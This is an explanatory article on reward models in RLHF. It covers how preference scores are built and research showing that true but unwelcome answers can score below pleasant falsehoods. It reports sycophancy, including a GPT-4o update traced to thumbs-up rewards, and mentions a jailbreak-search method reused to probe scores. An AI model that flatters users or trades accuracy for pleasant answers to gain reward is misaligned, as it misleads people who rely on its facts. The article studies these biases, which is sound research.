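# Reward models and the confusion of accuracy with desirability

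## What a reward model scores, and how a true answer can lose

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number rating how good the answer is. AI developers use these numbers to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The reward model is itself trained on people's judgments about which of several answers they preferred, and people prefer answers for many reasons besides accuracy. An accurate answer that brings bad news can therefore score lower than a cheerful wrong one.

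Reward models are important because of their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores. Developers now often add a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, for example, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no such checker.

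### From choices to a number

Suppose a user wants to open a café. She tells a chatbot that she expects monthly sales of £18,000 and monthly costs of £23,000, and that she has £30,000 in savings to cover any shortfall. She asks whether the plan will work. The chatbot could answer that the café will lose £5,000 a month and use up her savings in six months (the "loss answer"), or that it will make money from the first month (the "profit answer"). On her own figures, the loss answer is correct.

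A rater sees both answers and picks one, and many such choices make up a preference dataset. Some rating forms also ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a plain win or loss before training. According to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), the labels often blend several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which developers put into written guidelines and crowdworkers then interpret. The label records which answer won but not why. According to *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), this omission can let unwanted tendencies in the judgments pass into the reward model.

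The usual way to turn these wins and losses into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the quantity $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ as small as possible on average over all the pairs. That quantity is large when the rejected answer has the higher score and close to zero when the chosen answer is far ahead.

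If 70 out of 100 raters pick the profit answer, the best-fitting scores put it ahead by $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. The procedure does not check whether those 70 raters did the subtraction.

In practice, a reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and was trained in one pass over a set of human comparisons. The paper treats the score as a proxy for the "quality" of a response, with the quotation marks in the original. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score would not change any predicted preference, so a score of −3 does not by itself mean that an answer is bad. The formula can be used without assuming that human values are a single number, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading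 it as a local approximation to a more complicated process. Averaging over many raters does not make the score neutral. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the pooled score reflects how the developers sampled and combined the judgments.

An answer labeled "chosen" may still be incorrect. Lambert points out that it is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may also reward confidence in a wrong answer. Developers can train a different kind of scorer, an outcome reward model, on labels that mark each answer as right or wrong, so that its output estimates the probability that an answer is right. A Bradley–Terry score instead estimates how well an answer would do with raters like the ones who supplied the data.

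Developers use the scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In rejection sampling, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and developers train it further on the best-scoring ones. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N answers and returns the one with the top score, with no further training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes that models of human preference are also used to evaluate other models automatically, as well as to train them. Any bias in the score, such as a tendency to mark down bad news, affects all these uses.

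### Four meanings of "positive"

Researchers and users call an answer "positive" in at least four senses, and they can easily mistake a test of one for a test of another.

Valence is the goodness or badness of the situation an answer describes. The loss answer has negative valence because losing £5,000 a month is bad for the user, however kindly anyone tells her. Language models register this property. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) tested three small language models on prompts containing good or bad news, measuring whether the likely next words leaned positive after good news and negative after bad news. They did so for 79% of the good-news prompts in the weakest case, and for 95% of the bad-news prompts in the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. These were not reward models, but developers build reward models from language models, so the information is probably available to a reward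 model too. The results don't show whether it affects the score.

Tone is the warmth or harshness of the wording. "This plan is a failure and burns £5,000 a month" and "You've set your figures out clearly, and they show a gap of £5,000 a month that we should look at" report the same loss. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for biases in reward models and in LLM judges, which are language models that grade answers in place of a human rater. It uses the term "sentiment bias" for differences in judgment that come from emotional tone. Its example compares a regretful statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with a delighted statement of the opposite. This varies tone and truth but involves almost no valence, because nobody is better off if one number is larger than the other.

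Agreement with the user is distinct from both accuracy and good news. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's claim, preference or work when the facts call for correction. Zhou and colleagues list it separately from sentiment bias. Their example is an answer that agrees with a user who believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9. In the café case, agreement and good news coincide because the user hopes to hear that the plan works. Suppose instead that her figures were swapped, so that she expected £23,000 of sales against £18,000 of costs, but she had convinced herself that the café was doomed. Agreeing with her would then mean giving her false bad news. A reward model that favours agreement would raise that answer's score, and one that favours pleasant facts would lower it. This distinction matters in practice. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that OpenAI traced the excessive sycophancy of an April 2025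 update to GPT-4o partly to a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such clicks could reflect agreement, warmth or welcome news.

Moral acceptability, the last of these qualities, concerns what an answer recommends or helps someone do. The answer "Tell the bank you expect £25,000 of sales and the loan will cover the gap" is friendly and offers the user a happy outcome, but it recommends fraud. An accurate account of how the café's previous owner defrauded the same bank is morally acceptable, even though it describes something immoral.

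Tone is the easiest of these to study, because an experimenter can rewrite an answer in a warmer voice and keep every fact. Valence is harder because, for any single question with a definite answer, changing how pleasant the facts are makes a correct answer wrong. Turning the loss into a profit, for example, makes the answer false unless the experimenter also changes the user's figures. Zhou and colleagues separate the qualities that matter to the task from irrelevant attributes such as style. Tone is one of the irrelevant attributes, but valence is not, because it is part of the content that the judge should be checking.

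### A toy score

A conflict pair consists of a true but unpleasant answer and a false but pleasant answer to the same question, such as the loss answer and the profit answer. The numbers below illustrate how the true answer can lose under a very simple score. They don't describe any actual reward model.

Let

$$r = a \cdot c + b \cdot v$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $v$ is +1 for pleasant content and −1 for unpleasant content. The weight $a$ is the correctness sensitivity: how much the score rises when an answer is right, with valence held fixed. The weight $b$ sets the valence bias. Going from unpleasant to pleasant content, with correctness held fixed, raises the score by $2b$.

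The loss answer is correct and unpleasant, so it scores $a - b$. The profit answer is wrong and pleasant, so it scores $b$. The true answer therefore leads by $a - 2b$. For comparison, take the user with healthy figures, for whom the true answer is also the pleasant one. There the true answer leads by $a + 2b$. With $a$ fixed at 1.5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives these chances that a rater prefers the true answer:

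| Weight on valence, b | True answer is bad news | True answer is good news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 92% |
| 1 | 38% | 97% |

The true answer still scores higher in the conflict pair when $b = 0.5$, though by less than it should. When $b = 1$ it scores lower, even though correctness still adds 1.5 points to the score.

The percentages are predictions about raters. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps only the top-scoring answer, changes more abruptly. Given just these two answers, it always returns the true one when $b$ is below 0.75 and the false one when $b$ is above 0.75. Overall accuracy can hide this change completely. Developers often test a reward model by counting how often it ranks the better answer first. If conflict pairs made up 5% of such a test and the other pairs had nothing to do with bad news, the toy reward model with $b = 1$ would get every conflict pair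 wrong and still be 95% accurate.

A true answer can also lose because $a$ is small. A reward model does not receive $c$ as an input and has to infer from the text whether the answer is right. If the café's question required a complicated cash-flow forecast instead of a subtraction, $a$ might fall to 0.2. A valence weight of only 0.25 would then reduce the true answer's chance of winning to 43%. Zhou and colleagues distinguish judgment error, where a judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess quality, from judgment bias, where something irrelevant shifts the verdict while quality stays the same. The two look alike in a single lost comparison, and their effects add up in the toy score, so the less a reward model can tell about the truth, the less valence it takes to make the true answer lose.

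The formula also implies that a reward model can learn a valence bias only from pairs in which one answer is more pleasant than the other. When both are equally pleasant, $b \cdot v$ cancels out of the difference, and the comparison carries no information about $b$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the corresponding result for agreement, where only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a difference in reward between the two kinds. So a fairly small number of pairs in which truth and pleasantness conflict, judged by raters who dislike bad news, could determine the value of $b$ that the model applies to every other answer.

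The weight on valence has to be measured, and one early result suggests a small effect, at least for tone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines preference data in which the chosen answers were slightly more positive in tone than the rejected ones, but sentiment did very little to separate the two groups. This result does not apply directly to valence, because sentiment measured over a whole dataset mixes wording with subject matter, and the dataset may include few pairs in which the truth was unwelcome. Real scores are also more complicated than $a \cdot c + b \cdot v$. For example, valence might matter a great deal in medical answers and hardly at all in answers about tax.

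### When desirability belongs in the score

A reward model that tracked only accuracy would be a poor guide for training a chatbot. Correct instructions for making a chemical weapon should still score below a refusal. Questions of taste may have no accurate answer. Lambert contrasts two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can only say which one is nicer, with the question of who is president of the United States. If the café's owner asks which of two names sounds more inviting, the reward model should score how much raters like each answer.

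A reward model should also score tact, within limits. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, gives the example of a user whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic does not want Claude to deceive the user to comfort them, but Claude may point out that hindsight brings a clarity nobody had at the time, and that grief reflects how much the user cared. Claude may also leave some things unsaid. For example, a patient with a difficult diagnosis may want to talk it through without hearing the odds of a treatment working. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It counts selective emphasis among the ways to deceive, so an answer that praised the café's location and left out the £5,000 would fail this standard even if every sentence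 were true.

Desirability should not affect whether a factual claim is judged true. OpenAI (2025) distinguished factual questions from matters of taste and morality in a version of its Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave. On matters of taste, models should converse casually and respect the user's preferences. On moral questions, they should generally give context without a verdict, with exceptions for fundamental human rights. On objective questions, the facts in the answer should not change with the user's phrasing, and models should not tell even white lies. The document also ranks answers under uncertainty, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Pleasantness is not a factor in this ranking. OpenAI has since replaced this version with one organised around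 five values, announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

The café question involves both fact and judgement. It is a matter of arithmetic that the plan loses £5,000 a month on the stated figures. The £18,000 sales figure is a forecast, and sensible people could disagree about it. Whether to open anyway is the user's own decision. The rater gives the whole answer one label, and the reward model returns one number for it. A low score for the answer that reports the loss is therefore weak evidence of a valence bias on its own, since the answer may have been curt or lectured her about her savings, and either would be a fair reason to mark it down. The suspicion becomes serious when the two answers are equally kind and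 complete and the true one still scores lower.

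## How reward models score answers when the right answer is negative

A direct test for valence bias is to ask a question whose right answer is something bad and see how negative answers score. Christian and colleagues did this with ten publicly available reward models, using answers so short that they could test every possible one. When the question called for something bad, negative words scored higher on average than positive ones. Other results from the study suggest that some bias against negative answers remains, but the evidence for this is weaker.

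### Every word as an answer

In January 2025, the researchers chose ten models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Nine ranked in the top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. The largest had 27 billion. The first question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, such as words, parts of words, emoji and fragments of computer code. The models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens in their vocabulary, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

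Some form of the word "love" scored highest in eight of the ten models. The bottom of the list varied more. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the lowest scores went to slurs and to words for murder and sexual violence. In a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, the lowest scores went mostly to broken fragments of code. So a very low score can mean that a reply is offensive or just that it is useless, and two reward models with similar benchmark results can differ in which they penalise more.

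To measure the role of sentiment, the researchers used two word lists standard in psychology. BING sorts words into positive and negative, and AFINN-111 grades each word from −5 to 5. On both lists, positive words tended to score higher as replies to the "greatest" question, as they should.

The researchers then fitted one line through the positive words and another through the negative ones. The slope of each line gives the change in score for each extra point of sentiment. A steep slope among positive words means the model gives very different scores to mildly pleasant and very pleasant words. A shallow slope among negative words means it gives similar scores to words for mildly bad and terrible things. They repeated the exercise with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

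| Question asks for | Steeper slope on average | Models with this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| the greatest thing ever | positive words | 8 of 10 |
| the best thing ever | positive words | 9 of 10 |
| the worst thing ever | negative words | 5 of 10 |

The last row shows that negative words scored higher on average when the question asked for the worst thing ever. This suggests that reward models don't just add points for pleasant words whatever the question, since "love" would then score well here too. Christian and colleagues compare the result with a known effect in people, who attend more to the attractions of two holidays when choosing which to take, and more to the drawbacks when choosing which to cancel.

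The reversal was less consistent than the original pattern, since only five of the ten models had the steeper slope among negative words. A steeper slope means that a model makes finer distinctions among those words, so the other five could still have ranked every negative word above every positive one as an answer to "worst".

In principle, the two questions together could measure any bias that remains. Suppose that each point of positive sentiment adds $m$ to the score when the question asks for something good and subtracts $m$ when it asks for something bad. Suppose it also adds $b$ regardless of the question. The slope across all the words is then

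$$\text{slope}_{\text{best}} = m + b, \qquad \text{slope}_{\text{worst}} = -m + b$$

and the average of the two slopes is $b$. With invented slopes of +0.5 and −0.3, for example, $m$ would be 0.4 and $b$ would be 0.1. Such a model would reverse its ranking correctly and still have a small bias towards pleasant words. Christian and colleagues did not report this calculation, and their comparison of positive with negative words within each question doesn't determine $b$. The calculation also assumes that "best" and "worst" have equally strong effects, which may be false.

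Word frequency complicates any such estimate. Common English words scored higher than rare ones as answers to "best" in all ten models, and as answers to "worst" in seven. Positive words are also more common in English, so some of the apparent reward for pleasantness may be a reward for familiarity. When the researchers held sentiment fixed, the frequency effect remained clear in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". They didn't report the effect of sentiment with frequency held fixed.

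### Longer answers to "the worst thing ever"

The main evidence that reward models give lower scores to negative answers comes from a search for longer replies. Nobody can score every possible sentence, so Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that other researchers developed to find text that bypasses a chatbot's safety training. It starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly uses the model's gradients to propose swaps that should raise the score, keeping the number of tokens fixed. Christian and colleagues also ran it in reverse to find the lowest-scoring replies. They searched only the smallest of their ten models, which has 2 billion parameters.

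The table gives the highest and lowest scores the researchers reported. The short replies are two or three tokens long and answer questions that ask for a response "in one word". For the longer replies, they dropped that instruction.

| Question | Short replies: highest | Short replies: lowest | Longer replies: highest | Longer replies: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing | 9.4 | −12.6 | – | – |
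| Best thing | 8.3 | −12.4 | 9.7 | −17.0 |
| Worst thing | 4.6 | −12.5 | 7.7 | −16.0 |

The top short replies to "worst" were "regret" and "despair", with some stray punctuation. These are sensible answers, but they scored about half as high as the top answers to "best" and "greatest". Longer replies that stressed the question's subjectivity scored well for both "best" and "worst", especially "worst". The researchers suggest that this "might be reflective of a general avoidance of negative sentiments", even where a negative answer would be appropriate.

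The lower scores are hard to interpret, because only differences between answers to the same question are meaningful. The model might score every answer to "worst" a few points lower. Such a shift probably doesn't explain the gap between the highest scores, because the lowest scores are almost the same for all three short questions. But the lowest-scoring replies were mostly fragments of code, which a model might score alike after any question.

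The "subjective" replies may also have scored well because they are right. There is no agreed worst thing ever, and a person might reasonably say so. The search method also helped in some cases, as one of the best replies to "worst" grew out of a starting text that already described the question as subjective. Another search began with a row of x's, however, and still arrived at a garbled reply containing the words "Never measurable, debated", which scored 7.5. The same kind of start for "best" led to a reply about "authentic Love" that scored 9.7. This pair is the most suggestive result in the search, since the reply to "best" named something good while the reply to "worst" named nothing bad, but it is only a single pair of searches on one small model.

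### Evasive answers and words for groups of people

The one-word scores help test the idea that evasion is a way to avoid saying something negative. When the researchers plotted each token's score for "best" against its score for "worst", many tokens scored badly on both questions and some scored well on one. A few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own.

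Evasive words also scored very well when the question didn't call for a negative answer. In Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, "disputed" and "opinion" came third and fourth among all replies to "the greatest thing ever", behind "life" and "love". In another model of the same size, "subjective" came third. These models seem to reward noncommittal answers to contestable questions in general, so the high scores of such answers to "worst" are only weak evidence that the models penalize bad news. Evasion could still do harm when the facts are unwelcome. If the café's owner asks whether her plan will make money, "it depends" is a poor answer, because on her figures the plan loses £5,000 a month.

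Words for groups of people showed a different pattern. In several models, words such as "homosexuals" and "blacks" were among the lowest-scoring answers to "the greatest thing ever". In the search on the 2-billion-parameter model, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring replies to both "greatest" and "worst". A low score is correct for "worst", since calling any people the worst thing ever is hateful. The low score for "greatest" is harder to defend, and Christian and colleagues call the combination linguistic erasure. They suspect this is a side effect of training reward models to penalise harmful text, where such words often appear in the rejected answers.

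If the models had treated these words as names for bad things, the scores should have risen when the question changed to "worst". They stayed low, which suggests that the models penalised any mention of them. An accurate answer about a massacre or a hate crime might also lose points because of the words it has to use rather than because the news is bad, though the study did not test this.

### Comparison with human rankings

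The researchers also compared the ten models with people, using judgments from the website EloEverything. The site shows visitors two Wikipedia items, which can be things, people or concepts, and asks which they rank higher. It had collected about 1.8 million judgments from 12,515 users on more than 7,000 items. Each reward model scored these items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

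People and reward models agreed modestly in how they ranked the items. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between people and models averaged 0.29, which means they agreed on roughly 65% of pairs. Reward models agreed with one another much more, with an average of 0.55. Within the 100 items that people ranked highest, tau between people and models was 0.19. Within the lowest 100 it was 0.08, or agreement on about 54% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most models placed it substantially higher.

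These figures fit the finding that the models make finer distinctions among good things than among bad ones when the question is positive. The difference between 0.19 and 0.08 is somewhat uncertain, though. With 100 items, the correlation between two unrelated rankings typically differs from zero by about 0.07 by chance, and averaging over ten models only partly reduces this noise because the models are similar. The website's users are also volunteers who may not represent other people, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question.

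The comparison also does not show how the models would rank terrible things if asked for the worst. All the items were scored as answers to "greatest", and the order of answers that nobody should give matters little for a model's usefulness. The sentiment slopes changed with the question, and the models' agreement with people about the lowest-ranked items might change too.

### Questions with a factual answer

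The word "worst" in the question shows that the answer should be negative, so a reward model can do well by matching negative words to a negative question, without assessing what is true. The café question contains no such clue. The owner asks whether her plan will work, and the model has to do the subtraction, or at least recognise a correct one, to identify the unpleasant answer as right. A model that does well on "the worst thing ever" may therefore still fail on a conflict pair. An evasive or cheerful answer to "worst" also doesn't contradict any fact, so a high score for it is not evidence that a model would reward a pleasant falsehood.

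Reward models normally produce a meaningful score only at the end of an answer. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained them so that the score at each token also predicts the final score, which shows where an answer gains or loses value. In the version built on Qwen3-32B, the scores halfway through two answers identified the better one 89% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary training. Both methods were about 94% accurate on complete answers.

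This model gave "Rome" its highest score as an answer to a question about the capital of Italy. The score for "It is Rome" fell over the first two words and recovered much of the loss at "Rome". Adding "also known as The Eternal City" lowered the score at first, but it then partly recovered. Adding the incorrect phrase "also known as The City of Love" lowered the score, as did changing the answer to "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia. In another example, a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8, and the score dropped sharply at the mistake.

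In these examples, the model gives higher scores to correct answers and to shorter ones. Nikulkov trained it on about 80,000 comparisons that Skywork had also used for its 8-billion-parameter reward model, one of the ten that Christian and colleagues studied. Ordinary preference data can evidently teach a model to penalise simple errors. The examples show that the correctness sensitivity $a$ in the toy score can be well above zero on easy questions. They don't test the effect of valence, and so don't measure $b$, because a correct answer such as "The capital of Italy is Rome" isn't disappointing.

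Model size probably matters here. Nikulkov also tested ordinary reward models on the factuality part of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the earlier benchmark. The models built on Qwen3 scored 37.5 with 0.6 billion parameters, 40.2 with 8 billion and 72.6 with 32 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 59.8, so size is not the only factor. Seven of the ten models in the one-word study had 8 billion parameters or fewer. If such models often can't distinguish true answers from false ones, even a slight preference for pleasant content could determine which answer in a conflict pair scores higher. The larger reward models that companies use to train their chatbots may do better, but Christian and colleagues could not include any because no major laboratory had released one at the time. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues,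 2026) reports that reward models also differ for reasons unrelated to size, such as the language model each one started from.

### Undesirable answers that score well

Other studies have found that reward models can give high scores to answers most people would call undesirable, the opposite of what a general preference for nice content would predict. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that they can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. The first version of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which appeared in May 2026 as *Misaligned by Reward*, reported that the models "often prefer socially undesirable options".

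That version covered seven models, most of them small and fairly old, including two chat models used in place of reward models. One test used pairs of short stories in which a character either follows or breaks a social norm. The five actual reward models scored the norm-following story higher in 55% to 70% of pairs, and the two chat models did so in fewer than half. In October 2026 Ghazaryan and Dönmez published a revised version centred on five stronger reward models, which scored the norm-following story higher in 88% to 95% of pairs. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence about stronger models.

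Even the higher figures don't show that the models recognise moral behaviour, because these stories pair moral behaviour with happy outcomes. In one example, Jerry can't find his toothbrush. If he buys a new one, a coworker compliments his shiny teeth. If he uses his partner's, she ends the relationship and throws him out. A reward model that only favoured happy endings would choose correctly.

The stereotype results fit less well with the idea that reward models have a single preference for the desirable. The models scored sentences such as "He came here illegally" and "He is a legal citizen" as continuations of "My professor is a Hispanic man". Of the eight models with the best RewardBench scores in the revised study, seven tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion, but all eight tended to favour stereotypes about gender. Relevance also affected scores more than offensiveness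 did. Four of the five main models scored a stereotyped but relevant sentence above an irrelevant one, such as "The knee was bruised", in 87% to 95% of pairs.

The revised paper also includes a test that comes closer to isolating valence. Ghazaryan and Dönmez took 4,807 pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, and had five reward models score both as replies to "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" Neither scenario answers this yes-or-no question, so a model with a general preference for pleasant content should have tended to score the more pleasant one higher. The models mostly showed no such preference, scoring the more pleasant scenario higher in 42%, 50%, 51%, 54% and 59% of pairs, an average of 51%. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest figure. Differences in length barely affected these results.

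When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for a situation a person would find pleasant, the same models scored the more pleasant one higher in 69% to 79% of pairs. As with "best" and "worst", whether pleasantness raised the score depended largely on the prompt. Two of the five models were also among the ten in the one-word study, and their results were similar to the others'.

This is better evidence against a general valence bias than the one-word scores, because it uses whole sentences and varies the events they describe. However, reward models are rarely trained on replies that don't match the question, so their scores here may be partly noise. The scenarios are also invented, so no reply is true or false, and a model could pass this test and still score a false report of a profit above a true report of a loss. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not include a prompt asking for an unpleasant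 situation, which would have shown whether the models reward bad events as readily when the user requests them.

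## How much positive or negative wording moves the score

The one-word answers and invented scenarios in the earlier studies differed in many ways besides how pleasant they were. For a more controlled test, researchers have rewritten the same answer in a more positive or negative tone and measured how much the score changed, with both reward models and LLM judges. The results depend on which answer gets the emotional wording and on whether the rewrite also changes what the answer claims.

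### Why average scores mislead

The simplest way to measure the effect of sentiment is to collect some positive answers and some negative ones, average the scores in each group, and subtract. If $R(x, y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and there are $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative answers, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{positive}} R(x,y) \; - \; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{negative}} R(x,y)$$

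Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, point out that the positive and negative answers may differ in more than sentiment. Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment entirely but takes 2 points off any answer full of typing errors. If 60% of the negative answers and 20% of the positive ones have such errors, the positive group will average 0.8 points higher. Collecting more answers of the same kind won't remove this gap. Such differences can also hide a real preference for positive wording, for example if the negative answers tend to be more detailed and the model rewards detail. The early finding that sentiment barely separated chosen from rejected answers in preference data could be misleading for the same reason.

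What we want to know is how the score would change if the same answer became positive instead of negative and everything else stayed the same. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

Here $Y(1)$ is the positive version of an answer and $Y(0)$ is the negative version. Only one of the two exists in the data, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the other. They told it to make each text positive or negative and "change *nothing* else".

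### Rewriting the answer twice

GPT-4o did not fully follow the rewriting instructions. For example, it nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever else it was supposed to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite would therefore mistake the benefit of better spelling for an effect of the new sentiment.

RATE deals with this by asking for a second rewrite that turns the text back to its original sentiment. It then compares the two rewrites with each other and ignores the original's score. Write $y^{+}$ for a positive rewrite of answer $y$ and $y^{-}$ for a negative one, with a second sign for the second rewrite, so that $y^{+-}$ is a text made positive and then turned back. The difference for an answer that started out negative is

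$$\delta = R(x, y^{+}) - R(x, y^{+-})$$

and for one that started out positive it is

$$\delta = R(x, y^{-+}) - R(x, y^{-})$$

In both cases, $\delta$ is the score of a positive rewrite minus the score of a negative one. GPT-4o has tidied both texts, so the effect of the tidying on the score should cancel out. The estimate is the average of $\delta$ over all the answers.

Reber and colleagues prove that this average is correct in expectation under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may fix typing errors, but it must fix them equally often when making a text cheerful and when making it gloomy. The second is that side effects add to the score separately from sentiment, so that a typing error changes the score by the same amount in a cheerful review as in a gloomy one. They present the proof as evidence that the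 method can work, and real rewrites may break either assumption.

To test the method, the researchers needed an attribute whose true effect they already knew. They chose whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They then scrambled the spelling of some words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. One scrambled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also repaired the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Based on the single rewrite, the vowel would appear to lower the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole set, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero as the researchers scrambled more words, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

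### The worst movie and the best movie

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. The naive method, which compares averages, gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller ones for sentiment. It had therefore understated the models' response to sentiment, though the paper doesn't establish why.

The paper's appendix lists scores from one of the models, ArmoRM, for GPT-4o's positive and negative rewrites of 18 randomly chosen texts. Eight are film reviews, and ten are chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset released by Anthropic. The positive rewrite scored higher than the negative one in 13 cases, lower in four, and the same in one. The average gap was 0.020 for the chatbot answers and 0.007 for the reviews, where the scores run from about 0.035 to 0.11. Eighteen texts are too few for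 a precise estimate of the effect, but they help show what the rewrites changed.

| Positive rewrite | Negative rewrite | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a degree "prepares you" | what a degree is "unable to" provide | 0.109 | 0.039 |
| a "wonderful" seafood soup | a "disappointing" seafood soup | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| vegetables that are "exciting options" | vegetables that are "unpopular choices" | 0.107 | 0.090 |
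| it's "great" to try relaxation techniques | it's "frustrating" to try them | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| "enjoying" a cigarette a day | "suffering from" a cigarette a day | 0.049 | 0.052 |
| "the best movie" | "the worst movie" | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The last row shows the main problem with using RATE to measure the effect of tone. A review that calls a film the best makes the opposite claim from one that calls it the worst, so changing the tone also changes the claim. The second rewrite can't correct for this because it restores the claim along with the tone, and the estimate therefore includes the effects of both.

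This rewrite also contradicts itself, because GPT-4o changed the verdict to "the best movie" but kept the reviewer's rating of "a 2 instead of a 1". ArmoRM scored the positive version below the negative one, perhaps because of this contradiction.

The largest gap in the table is in the degree row, where the question asked what the degree offers and the negative rewrite listed what it doesn't. A reward model should give that answer a lower score for being unhelpful or false, regardless of how it treats negative wording. The degree and soup rows together account for about 60% of the total gap in the ten chatbot answers. The two rows that come closest to changing only the tone, on relaxation and cigarettes, have gaps of less than 0.01 in opposite directions.

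The toy score from earlier makes the mixture explicit. Add a term $k$ for how much the score rises when the wording goes from negative to positive. Suppose that each original answer is correct, and that the rewriter flips the facts along with the tone. Then

$$\delta = \begin{cases} k + 2b + a & \text{if the original was positive} \\ k + 2b - a & \text{if the original was negative} \end{cases}$$

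since the positive version is the true one in the first case and the false one in the second. With equal numbers of positive and negative originals, the correctness sensitivity $a$ cancels out of the average. The tone effect $k$ and the valence bias $b$ remain, and nothing in the data separates them.

This may not matter much for a film review, since a review's sentiment is largely its verdict, but it matters a great deal for the café. A rewriter told to make the loss answer positive and change nothing else could soften the wording or announce a profit, and these are very different tests. Reber and colleagues accept that the instruction defines the attribute and recommend reading the rewrites to check them. They also found that some texts have no sentiment to reverse. For example, the rewrite of a neutral question about whether folded clothes should be "perfectly square" changed the phrase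 to "frustratingly square".

### A regression on text features

Another approach is to label many features of each answer and use a regression to divide the score among them. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, did this for the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo recorded whether each text had each of 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted

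$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau \, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two texts in a pair have in common, such as the prompt. This removes one flaw of the naive method, because positive answers no longer gain from being answers to more cheerful questions. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ estimates how many points a feature adds when the other labels are the same.

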